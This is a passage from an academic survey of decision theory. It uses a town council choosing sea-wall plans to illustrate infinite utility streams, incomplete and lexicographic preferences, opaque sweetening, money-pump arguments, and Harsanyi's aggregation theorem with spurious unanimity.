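The agent may still be able to calculate an *expected* utility. Suppose it starts with a 1/4 probability of pressing on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, leaving a 1/2 probability of never pressing. The expected utility is 0. After ten days without a press, the probability that it will ever press has dropped to 1 in 1,025, and the expected utility is about −9.98. The agent can calculate these values without observing an infinite history. This approach fits naturally in Jeffrey's theory, where the proposition "someone presses the button some day" can have a utility directly.

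This works only when the probabilities are themselves easy to calculate. If the button is pressed when a randomly chosen computer program finishes running, no method can calculate the probability that it is ever pressed to arbitrary accuracy. An agent with such beliefs has a well-defined expected utility that it cannot calculate.

### Discounting and incomplete rankings

Economists often deal with endless futures by discounting. If no year is worth more than 1 and the yearly discount factor is 0.99, an endless history is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This works only if value does not grow too fast. If each year is 2% better than the one before, the discounted value of each year still rises by about 1%, because 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, and the total is infinite.

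Discounting also violates the principle that timing alone does not matter. Ord objects that it changes how we rank finite futures in order to solve a mathematical problem about infinite ones. This objection is strong when the infinite total is the only reason for discounting. A council that gives flooding in year 200 only 13% of the weight of flooding today needs a better reason than avoiding an infinite total.

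Another option is to leave some histories unranked. Under the overtaking criterion, one history is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A history worth 1 in every century is then better than one worth 0 in the first century and 1 in all the others, though both totals are infinite. But the criterion ranks neither (1, 0, 1, 0, …) nor (0, 1, 0, 1, …) above the other, because the first is ahead after every odd-numbered century but level after every even-numbered one, so neither stays ahead.

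Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no real-valued function can preserve the overtaking criterion either. One can fill in the missing comparisons, but not in a way that anyone could write down. Ord reports that any ranking that satisfies the two principles either is incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice, a mathematical principle that guarantees certain objects exist without describing them. The council could know that a complete, impartial ranking exists and still be unable to find out how it ranks two histories.

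### Tarsney's stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule for comparing gambles without using expected values. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost everyone accepts that we should not choose a dominated option. The rule can even rank gambles with infinite expectations. For example, a St Petersburg gamble with 1 added to every payoff dominates the ordinary one.

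On its own, the rule seems too weak to replace expected value. Suppose the council can either add 1 to the world's value for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 3. The gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5, but it does not dominate, because it has only a 50% chance of adding at least 1.

Tarsney's idea is that only the total value of the world matters, and that the council is very unsure how much value exists elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with fairly fat tails, centred on 0 with a scale of 10.

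| Chance that the total is at least | Certain 1 | Even chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 8.0% |

The gamble now gives a better chance of reaching each level, including those between the rows, so it dominates. Tarsney proves that enough background uncertainty of the right kind makes an option with a higher expected value dominate.

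It is much harder for a long shot to do so. A one-in-a-million chance of 3 million has an expected value of 3, but it can raise the chance of reaching any level by at most one in a million. In the example, a guaranteed gain of 1 raises the chance of reaching 0 from 50% to 54.8%, so the long shot does not dominate it. The council may take the long shot but does not have to. This matches many people's view that such gambles are optional rather than irrational.

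Under this rule, what the council ought to do now depends on its uncertainty about the value of distant galaxies, a problem Beckstead and Thomas would recognise. Tarsney defends this dependence, but it is close to what makes timid theories look strange. The rule also gives up completeness because it leaves many pairs of options unranked. It is an alternative to expected utility theory for extreme gambles and does not vindicate the theory's claim to rank them.

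### Ord's infinite numbers

Ord keeps the sums but uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities and follow most of the ordinary rules of arithmetic. He represents an endless sum by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … these are 1, 2, 3, …, and he calls the resulting infinite number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is ω − 1. Every improvement raises the value of a history, and swapping finitely many centuries leaves it unchanged. This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra, because ω is not a real number.

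Deciding when two sequences stand for the same number requires a rule for which sets of positions count as "large". The difference between the running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which equals 1 if the odd positions count as large and 0 if the even positions do. Either choice is consistent, and nobody can fully specify a complete rule. Ord counts a comparison as settled only if it holds under every possible rule, which gives the same ranking as the overtaking criterion. His method also measures *how much* better one history is than another, which the council needs to know to weigh histories by their probabilities.

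Ord values the St Petersburg gamble at about log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. A half chance of playing is worth half as much. The method therefore does not treat all infinite prospects as equally good. But the gamble is still worth more than anything it can pay out, so a council that paid its full value for a ticket would be certain to regret it.

Another problem is that delaying a history lowers its value. If (1, 2, 3, …) starts one century later, with a 0 in front, it becomes (0, 1, 2, …), and its value falls by ω. The Pareto principle requires the delayed history to be worse, even though this looks unfair to later times, because subtracting 1 from every century of the original gives the same result. Comparing value across space is even harder, because the method needs a starting point from which to add, and the universe has no obvious centre.

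Ord's values violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Any chance of a future worth ω, even one in a trillion, is better than the certainty of playing the St Petersburg gamble, so no probability is small enough to balance the two. Ord says one could drop the axiom or allow infinitely small probabilities. Either way, his theory ranks any ordinary chance of an endless good future above every finite benefit. His best guess is that the remedy lies in limits on what people are morally required to do. It might be *better* for the council to give up the town for such a chance, but the council would be permitted to keep it.

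## Values that resist a single ranking

Even a council that plans for only two centuries may struggle to rank its options if it cares about more than one thing. Suppose it scores three plans on safety and heritage.

| | Safety | Heritage |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 8 | 3 |
| Retreat | 4 | 7 |
| Improved wall | 8.5 | 3.5 |

Retreat means moving the most exposed households inland and leaving the beach, the marsh and the old harbour as they are. The improved wall is the same wall with deeper foundations and a facing of local stone. Each score is a utility for one value alone, and the council has measured these utilities with lotteries.

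Having two values does not violate any axiom, because a single utility function can combine them. If safety has a weight of w and heritage a weight of 1 − w, the wall has a utility of 3 + 5w and retreat a utility of 7 − 3w. With w = 0.7, the wall has the higher utility, at 6.5 compared with 4.9 for retreat. The combination need not be a weighted sum, since the council could, for example, count heritage for less when the town is unsafe.

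A council violates the completeness axiom if it cannot say how much heritage a gain in safety is worth. It violates the continuity axiom if it gives safety absolute priority, so that no amount of heritage makes up for even the smallest loss of safety.

### The small-improvement argument

A council that prefers neither the wall nor retreat might be indifferent between them. One test is to add a stone facing that makes the wall slightly better on both scores. If the original wall and retreat were equally good, the improved wall would be better than retreat, by transitivity. But councillors who are torn between saving streets and saving a harbour will probably still be torn after the improvement. If so, they were not indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete.

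*Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) illustrates the point with the philosopher Ruth Chang's best-known case, in which a person choosing between careers in law and philosophy prefers neither to the other. The person likes each career better in some respects and has no settled rate for trading those respects against each other. Chang calls these hard choices.

The council may have a preference and not know what it is. It would then hesitate over the improved wall in the same way, so the hesitation alone cannot prove that its preferences are incomplete. Whether the hesitation reflects ignorance or incompleteness depends largely on why the council has no weight for safety. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, take two possible reasons from Isaac Levi. There may have been too little time to reconcile the values, or there may be no unique trade-off between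 them. They add that some ethical theories forbid the trade-off. On a Kantian view, putting a price on a person violates that person's dignity. Of these reasons, only a lack of time looks like ignorance of an existing answer.

Some economists avoid the problem by defining preference as choice. The council has to choose something, so its preferences are complete by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices. Under the economists' definition, a council that builds the wall because the meeting had to end prefers the wall, even though it has not judged the wall to be better.

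### A set of utilities

Expected utility theory can accommodate incomplete preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, a set of utility functions can represent them. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high according to every function in the set. The theorem requires the outcomes to form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of outcomes meets.

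Suppose the council accepts every weight for safety between 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Utility if w = 0.4 | Utility if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Retreat | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Improved wall | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The improved wall ranks above the original wall at every weight. Retreat ranks above both walls at a weight of 0.4 and below both at 0.6, so the council does not rank it against either. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single utility function can represent it.

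The theorem also makes the set of weights unique, in the sense that the ranking fixes its lowest and highest members. Removing every weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 would not change the ranking, because an option that ranks higher under both extremes also ranks higher under every weight between them. The council's preferences therefore determine the range of its uncertainty about the weight, but not which weight in that range is most reasonable.

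Imprecise beliefs can also leave gaps in a ranking. In the first sea-wall table, the choice depended on whether the probability of a large rise was above one third. A council that will say only that the probability is between 30% and 50% cannot rank building against not building, even though it has a single utility function. To represent gaps that come from either values or beliefs, theorists use a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function.

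The council still has to choose. One widely accepted rule excludes an option if another is at least as good according to every pair in the set and better according to at least one. Levi's rule allows only options that rank first according to at least one pair. According to the encyclopedia, the two rules usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose raised dunes score 5.3 on both safety and heritage, and the only other options are the wall and retreat. The dunes beat the wall at a weight of 0.4 and retreat at 0.6, so the first rule doesn't exclude them. Levi's rule does, because at every weight either the wall or retreat scores at least 5.5.

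The disagreement disappears if the council may toss a coin to choose between the wall and retreat. The toss has an expected utility of 5 + w, which is at least 5.4 at every permitted weight, so it beats the dunes. But this is peculiar, because the toss must end in either the wall or retreat, and neither is better than the dunes. Harvey Lederman uses a principle against preferences of this kind to argue that incompleteness is paradoxical.

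A more cautious rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It chooses retreat, with a minimum of 5.2, over the wall, with a minimum of 5.0. Critics object that this rule ignores every figure except the lowest. A mixed rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures, and with equal weights it scores the wall and retreat at 5.5 each. Both rules compare figures from different utility functions, which makes sense only if the functions share a scale. The theorem does not provide that scale, because preferences do not fix the zero or unit of each function, so it has to come from something else.

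### Opaque sweetening

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raised a puzzle about incomplete preferences and chance. In a sea-wall version, a council has two sealed envelopes, one holding a contract for the wall and the other a contract for retreat. A coin toss decided which envelope holds which contract, and the council doesn't know how the coin landed. The left envelope also contains a grant that would raise the safety and heritage scores of the plan inside by 0.5 each. With the grant, retreat would score 4.5 on safety and 7.5 on heritage.

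| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Improved wall | Improved retreat |
| Right envelope | Retreat | Wall |

The left envelope has an expected utility of 5.5 + w and the right one 5 + w. Every function in the set favours the left, so the council should take the grant. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between the improved wall and retreat, and if it landed tails, the choice is between improved retreat and the wall. The council does not rank the options in either pair, so it knows in advance that full information would leave it with no preference for the left envelope.

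*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* identifies the two principles in conflict. Stochastic dominance, which Tarsney used for extreme gambles, requires the council to prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of better outcomes. Under statewise maximality, the council need not prefer one gamble to another if, however things turn out, it will not prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's. The paper favors stochastic dominance, as does *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

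A short argument supports the same conclusion. The left envelope is better than the same envelope without its grant, however the coin landed. Without the grant, each envelope offers an even chance of the wall or retreat, so it is hard to see how one could be better than the other. So the left envelope with its grant must be better than the right one. The opposing argument relies on reading "no preference" as "equally good". If the council judged the envelopes equally good in both states, it would have no reason to take the left one, but it does not judge them equally good in either state.

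People who still want to reason state by state have to give up something else. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it includes the principle that one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival. *Hard Choices Made Harder* identifies a further handful of individually plausible constraints that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy together. Using a set of utilities keeps transitivity and independence, but the council must then sometimes prefer one gamble to another without preferring the first gamble's result in any state.

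### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

The best-known argument for completeness is that a person with incomplete preferences can give something up and get nothing in return. Suppose the council has approved the improved wall. A contractor offers to replace it with retreat, and the council, having no preference between the two, agrees. The contractor then offers to replace retreat with the ordinary wall, and the council agrees again. It now has a worse wall than the one it approved, although neither exchange went against its preferences.

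According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson has developed the most extensive version of this argument. He first uses it to argue for completeness, then relies on completeness to defend transitivity, continuity and independence. Elliott Thornley replies that the council can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the improved wall, it would refuse the ordinary one. Sami Petersen has turned this reply into a formal rule for choosing over time and shown that people who follow it are safe from such schemes.

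The council can also lose by refusing to trade. If it starts with the wall and could exchange it for retreat and then for the improved wall, keeping the original wall means missing an improvement. *Why Not Subagents*, an online discussion of the "Caprice Rule", considers the same sequence with pizza toppings. Someone who follows the rule and sees the second trade coming will make at least the first. They may stop at retreat, which they do not consider worse than the improved wall. They still cannot be described as maximising a single utility, because when no such loss is possible they may choose at random between retreat and either wall.

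The drawback of this protection is that what the council may do now depends on what it has turned down. Suppose two councils both have a contract for retreat and an offer of the ordinary wall. The one that gave up the improved wall must refuse the offer, while the one that never had the chance of the improved wall may accept. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle, decision-tree separability, that forbids this difference because both councils have the same choices ahead of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies by Thornley and Petersen strongly challenge the principle. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also concludes that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. Using a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari, he argues that the link between preferring something and being permitted to choose it is subtler than people usually assume. The council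 that must refuse the ordinary wall is an example, because its earlier choice rules out the wall even though the council does not think the wall worse than retreat.

Doody disagrees, holding that incomplete preferences are enough to leave people open to exploitation. That is true of a council that treats every offer as if it were the first, but one that keeps minutes and looks ahead can avoid the loss. The exploitation argument therefore supports a policy about how to choose more than it supports completeness.

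Jeffrey's weaker requirement, that one could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules, still excludes some preferences. The council meets it, because it could settle on any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and rank everything. A council would fail it by preferring both the wall and retreat to the dunes but preferring the dunes to a coin toss between the wall and retreat. Independence implies that a toss between two options that are each better than the dunes is also better than the dunes, so adding more comparisons could not remove the conflict.

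If the council's preferences pass Jeffrey's test, at least one ordinary utility function agrees with all of them, but that does not mean the council should adopt that function. A weight of 0.4 would commit the town to retreat and a weight of 0.6 to a wall, but the council has not judged either option better.

### Giving one value absolute priority

A council that puts safety first compares options by safety and considers heritage only when they tie. Its ranking has no gaps, but it violates the continuity axiom.

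In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence have an expected utility representation, even if they violate continuity. The utilities are lists of numbers, compared *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that Hausner's theorem does not specify the length of the lists. They add an axiom, Safety First, under which there is an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They prove that two numbers are enough if continuity holds among the remaining outcomes. The terrible outcome gets (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility.

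The expected value of the first number is then the negative of the probability of disaster. Suppose the disaster is a flood that destroys the town and kills the people in it.

| | Chance of disaster | Utility otherwise | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.1000% | 10 | (−0.001000, 9.99) |
| Dunes | 0.1001% | 100 | (−0.001001, 99.90) |

The wall wins because its chance of disaster is lower by one in a million, and it would still win if the dunes were worth a trillion. Estimates of flood risk over two centuries are never accurate to one in a million, and two real plans will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so in practice heritage would hardly ever affect the decision.

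The encyclopedia reports that some philosophers defend lexicographic utility as a formal version of the precautionary principle, the idea that policy should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible. H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2024 that the theory is hypersensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, and its defenders replied in 2025. A moral ban on killing the innocent faces a similar problem, since very many acts carry some small chance of killing someone.

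Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of events. They assume *memorylessness*, which means that an event either leaves the ranking of what may follow unchanged or makes everything that follows equally good. The resulting utility has a recursive form, much like the one Pitis derived, but with lists of numbers. In the case of a single terrible outcome, suppose the future after some safe step has a probability d of disaster and a second number v. Adding the step in front gives

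(−d, (1 − d)r + γv),

where r is the step's reward and γ a positive multiplier. If a decade of good harbour life has a reward of 5 and the future after it has a 2% chance of disaster and a second number of 40, then with γ = 0.9 the whole has a utility of (−0.02, 4.9 + 36), or (−0.02, 40.9).

They also prove that a decision problem with finitely many states and lexicographic rewards, like an ordinary one, always has a fixed policy, with no random choices, that is best from every starting state. If a council instead caps the risk of disaster and then maximises heritage, its best policy may need random choices and may depend on the starting state, because a cap violates independence as well as continuity. Their result as stated does not cover the formula above, because the proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted for delay, and the formula does not discount disaster at all.

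The paper accepts that lexicographic objectives are suitable only where people cannot trade one goal for another, and such cases may be uncommon. A sea wall is probably not one of them, because towns accept small risks to life for cheaper roads and open beaches, and few residents would call every one of those decisions a mistake.

### Thick values

The scores for safety and heritage are simplifications. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many human values, such as beauty, humour and health, are *thick* concepts, which both describe something and evaluate it. Judging whether someone was helpful means working out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the help served that aim. "Preference", by contrast, is a thin concept, since it records only that one option ranks above another, not why.

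Heritage is thick in this sense. To give the wall a 3 for heritage, the council has to know who used the harbour, what the stone quay meant to them and whether a copy of it would count. The 3 contains none of this information, so it is little help in judging a new plan, such as moving the quay inland stone by stone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise a separate objection, incommensurability. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It may make no sense to say that either is better overall. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates what people prefer.

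The alternative proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divides a decision into three stages. People first *evaluate* the options by each value separately, then *commensurate* the results by weighing them against each other where they can, and finally *decide* using a ranking that may have gaps. Which values people will weigh against each other depends on context. The council might trade safety against heritage when it sets next year's maintenance budget but refuse to do so when it decides the future of the whole harbour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would like AI systems to respect such gaps, because a system that filled them in could steer people towards outcomes they have not yet judged to be better.

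If some values are incommensurable, then completeness fails for some reasonable people. Thick concepts don't threaten any axiom, because a council can use them to reach its judgements and still rank every option. But as Meacham and Weisberg argued, the utility function then fits the ranking without describing the values behind it.

### Eckersley's cycles

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from population ethics that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have utility functions at all. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which applies to a council that compares the towns its policies might produce:

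- Town A is fairly small, and everyone in it has a very good life.
- Town B has A's residents, each slightly better off, and a great many more people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Town C has as many people as B, all equally well off, at a level just above B's poorest.
- Town D is the same as C except that everyone is slightly better off, though their lives are still barely worth living.

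B seems no worse than A, since it improves some lives and adds others worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because everyone in it is equally well off and it helps so many of the worst off. D is clearly better than C. But many people think that some town like A is at least as good as any town, however large, where life is barely worth living, including D. These four judgements form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can include them all.

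Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open, and proves that leaving only one open is never enough. If the council kept the first three judgements and declined to compare A with D, those three would still imply that D is better than A. The council must leave at least two of the four comparisons open.

He also considers a council that assigns a probability to each judgement. Whichever complete ranking is correct, at least one judgement in the cycle is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. With four judgements, at least one has at least a 25% chance of being false. In general, in a cycle of n + 1 judgements, at least one has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1) of being false.

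Eckersley suggests several ways to respond to such uncertainty, but admits that none is ideal: doing nothing, asking a person to decide, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the options as equal, or doing more research.

His theorems are sound, but they don't prove that the council should have no utility function. It could reject one of the four judgements, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does when he accepts that a town like D can be better than any town like A. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree so deeply. That is a good reason for the system to be uncertain about which ranking is right. But the version with probabilities assumes that each candidate is a complete ranking, so it suits someone who doubts every particular utility function but still thinks one of them may be correct.

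### Resolving a dilemma without a common scale

London and Mohseni propose examining the options more closely before weighing the values. They work in Jeffrey's framework, where "build the wall" is a proposition that always divides into more specific ones. *Refining* an option means distinguishing versions of it that the council had not considered.

With a single value, refinement helps because the council can pick the better version. If "build the wall" has a utility of 60 and turns out to cover two equally likely designs worth 80 and 40, the council can choose the one worth 80. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain from refining one's best option is above zero if refinement uses no resources and two conditions hold. First, the option's present utility must equal its expected utility after refinement, as 60 is the average of 80 and 40. They call this the reflection principle. Second,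 the council must think the versions might differ in value.

When two values conflict, refining an option may reveal a version of it that removes the conflict. Suppose the council realises that it could build the wall along the shore or set it back behind the marsh. It had assumed an 80% chance that "the wall" meant one along the shore.

| | Safety | Heritage |
|---|---|---|
| Wall along the shore (80%) | 7.75 | 1.75 |
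| Wall behind the marsh (20%) | 9 | 8 |
| Retreat | 4 | 7 |

The averages for the two walls are still 8 and 3, but the wall behind the marsh does better than both retreat and the wall along the shore on safety and on heritage. The council can choose it without deciding how much heritage to trade for safety, because it ranks first however the two are weighted.

London and Mohseni prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, two values must rank two options in opposite orders. Second, the council's uncertainty about what it will find must include a region of possible scores, with no gaps, where one version of an option beats both the other version and the rival option on both values. Refinement then reveals such a version "with positive probability".

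They call the condition on the council's uncertainty mild because it fails only if the council is certain that no version wins on both values. But the condition nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion, which is only that there is some probability of finding such a version. That probability could be one in a million. The theorem also cannot help a council that thinks it wrong to trade heritage for safety and finds, after a thorough search, that every safe plan destroys the harbour.

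The search takes time, and the sea may do damage before it ends. London and Mohseni therefore add a stopping rule for cases where each refinement has the same cost and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero. The council should keep refining its plans as long as the expected gain from the next refinement is at least equal to its cost.

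## Combining people who differ in beliefs and in patience

So far the council has ranked the town's futures by itself, even when weighing several values. But a town has many residents, and each may have a utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the residents' rankings and the town's ranking all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the town never overrules its residents when they agree, then the town's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. This suggests that one utility function can cover several perspectives. But the theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, and its weighted sum causes problems over time if some residents are more patient than others.

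### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose each resident ranks all lotteries over the town's possible futures, and there is also a ranking for the town as a whole. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

- Each resident's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The town's ranking satisfies them too.
- If every resident finds A at least as good as B, so does the town. If at least one resident also finds A strictly better, so does the town.

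The last condition is the Pareto principle, applied to people instead of centuries. It covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. Given all three conditions, and a suitable zero for each scale, the town's utility for any lottery A is

U(A) = w₁u₁(A) + … + wₙuₙ(A),

where u₁, …, uₙ are the residents' expected utilities and the weights are positive.

The sum follows from the conditions, even though none of them involves adding. In a town with two residents, Ana and Ben, each option can be described by a pair of numbers, Ana's expected utility followed by Ben's. If two options have the same pair, both residents are indifferent between them, so the town must be too. The town's utility therefore depends only on the pair.

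If one option has the pair (10, 0) and another has (0, 10), a coin toss between them has the pair (5, 5), because each resident values the toss at the average of the two options. The town also maximises expected utility, so it values the toss at the average too. Every option with the pair (5, 5) must therefore be worth halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to the town. The same reasoning applies to any two options and any chances, so the town's value must be a weighted sum of the residents' values, apart from an added constant. The weights are positive because an option that is better for one resident and no different for the other must be better for the town.

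The Pareto principle can conflict with valuing equality. Suppose one coin toss gives both residents 10 on heads and both 0 on tails, while another gives Ana 10 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each resident has an expected utility of 5 either way, so under the principle the town must be indifferent between the tosses. Someone who values equality may well prefer the first, because the second is certain to leave one resident with 10 and the other with 0. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles.

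A council with two values can object in the same way. If it thinks safety and heritage are each worth little without the other, it will prefer an even chance of both or neither to an even chance of one or the other. Its ranking can still satisfy all four axioms, with a utility for "both" greater than the sum of the utilities for "safety only" and "heritage only". So the perspectives have to add up only if the group must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, which expected utility theory alone does not require.

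### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that the theorem adds up von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which may not be amounts of well-being.

Suppose three possible futures give Ben well-being of 0, 25 and 100, and his attitude to gambles gives them utilities equal to the square roots of those numbers: 0, 5 and 10. In Harsanyi's sum of utilities, raising Ben from 0 to 25 counts as much as raising him from 25 to 100. In a sum of well-being, the second improvement counts three times as much. If every resident's utilities are square roots of well-being, the town maximises the total of those square roots, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off. This is a respectable moral view, but not utilitarianism.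 Both scales rank Ben's three futures in the same order, and Sen and Weymark see nothing in the theorem that makes the utility scale the right measure of the distances between them.

Harsanyi never answered this objection directly. He complained that Sen wanted to follow the utilitarian formula while refusing to call its ingredients welfare, which he thought a cumbersome form of camouflage. Greaves thinks he had a good reason for not seeing the point. She compares "well-being" with "big" applied to cubic boxes. Everyone can say which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. In her view, talk about how much better one life is than another was similarly unsettled before decision theory. If so, utilitarianism had no exact content for Harsanyi to miss. He made it exact by choosing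 a scale for well-being, and he could prove utilitarianism on that scale.

Greaves presents the claim about what the word meant as tentative. Her case also seems weaker wherever a part of well-being has a natural unit. Ten more years of life are twice as long as five, and someone who thinks they are also twice as good is making a claim about distances that does not come from gambles. Still, the dispute affects only how we describe the values behind the town's ranking. The weighted sum fits that ranking whether or not anyone calls its ingredients well-being.

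Greaves accepts a separate objection about the weights. Ben's preferences would fit equally well if we multiplied all his utilities by ten, so preferences alone cannot show whether a gain of 1 to Ben matters as much as a gain of 1 to Ana. Someone has to compare the two residents, and the theorem provides no method for this. Harsanyi addressed this in another argument, in which an observer ranks futures as if he had an equal chance of being each resident. But the observer still has to judge whether Ana's life after a flood would be worse than Ben's.

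### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's proof assumes that the probabilities are objective and known to everyone, but the probabilities of sea levels over two centuries are neither. Later proofs let each resident have her own probabilities, but according to Broome they reach Harsanyi's conclusion only through the Probability Agreement Theorem. By this theorem, if each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and social preferences satisfy both those axioms and the Pareto principle, then the individuals and society must all assign the same probability to every event.

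If the residents disagree, no ranking for the town can meet both requirements, so this result does not help the town settle the disagreement. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) calls it a central tenet of Savage's framework that rational people may reasonably hold different beliefs, so the problem can arise even when all the residents reason well.

Suppose Ana lives behind the proposed wall. If the sea rises fast, the wall will save her house, but if it rises slowly, she will have paid for a wall she didn't need. Ben plans to open a café on top of the wall. He will do well if the sea rises slowly, but a fast rise would wreck the café. Ana is 90% sure of a fast rise, and Ben is 90% sure of a slow one. The table gives their utilities for building the wall, on a common scale where not building it is worth 0 to each.

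| | Fast rise | Slow rise | Probability of a fast rise | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | −20 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Ben | −20 | 10 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | any | −10 |

Both residents want the wall because they disagree about how fast the sea will rise, and each expects to be the one who gains. By the Pareto principle, the town should then want it too. But however fast the sea rises, one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 20. If the town gives them equal weight, the wall is a bad idea whatever probability it assigns to a fast rise.

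Unequal weights help only if the town takes sides. If Ana's weight is w, Ben's is 1 − w and the town's probability of a fast rise is p, then the wall's expected utility for the town is

60(p − ½)(w − ½) − 5.

This is positive only if p and w are both well above one half or both well below it. The town must favour Ana's interests and share her beliefs, or favour Ben's interests and share his.

The disagreement need not be so large. Suppose Ana puts the probability of a large rise in sea level at 50% and Ben at 40%. Ana would rather have a promenade than a marsh, and Ben the reverse. Let E be the event that the sea rises a lot, or that it does not and a ten-sided die shows 1. Ana gives E a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and Ben gives it 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%. If the plan is to build the promenade if E happens and restore the marsh otherwise, Ana thinks it will probably produce the promenade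 and Ben thinks it will probably produce the marsh, so both prefer it to the reverse plan. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) shows that when events are finely divisible, as Savage requires, one can always construct such a plan for two people whose probabilities differ and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

Mongin had earlier proved that, under some technical conditions, a town that satisfies Savage's axioms and prefers an option whenever all its residents strictly prefer it must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single resident. If the town must also be indifferent whenever all its residents are, as in Harsanyi's theorem, no ranking meets these requirements.

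### Why the town may ignore such agreement

Mongin reports that most people who write about this conflict would keep the axioms and give up the Pareto principle. He thinks there is a more direct argument against the principle, which does not depend on whether a town must satisfy Savage's axioms. The town needs a reason to rank building above not building. Ana and Ben's preference for building is not itself a reason, since people's preferences may reflect only their tastes or things they have failed to consider. Their reasons for the preference might give the town one, but those reasons conflict. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

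Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they think backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without disturbing their traditions. An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge once everyone agrees, but Mongin thinks the organisation should give this agreement no weight.

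Mongin separates what citizens prefer from what they have the right to decide, so this need not be undemocratic. If Ana and Ben vote for the wall, their right to choose may oblige the council to build it, but their vote does not show that the wall is better for the town. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, take a similar view of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, so each must think his chance of winning is better than five in six. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they do not say that anyone should stop it.

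The distinction is convincing, and it limits what the Pareto principle can require when beliefs differ. Even if two people are free to bet against each other, a ranking of which futures are better does not have to count their bet as an improvement.

### Judging outcomes only

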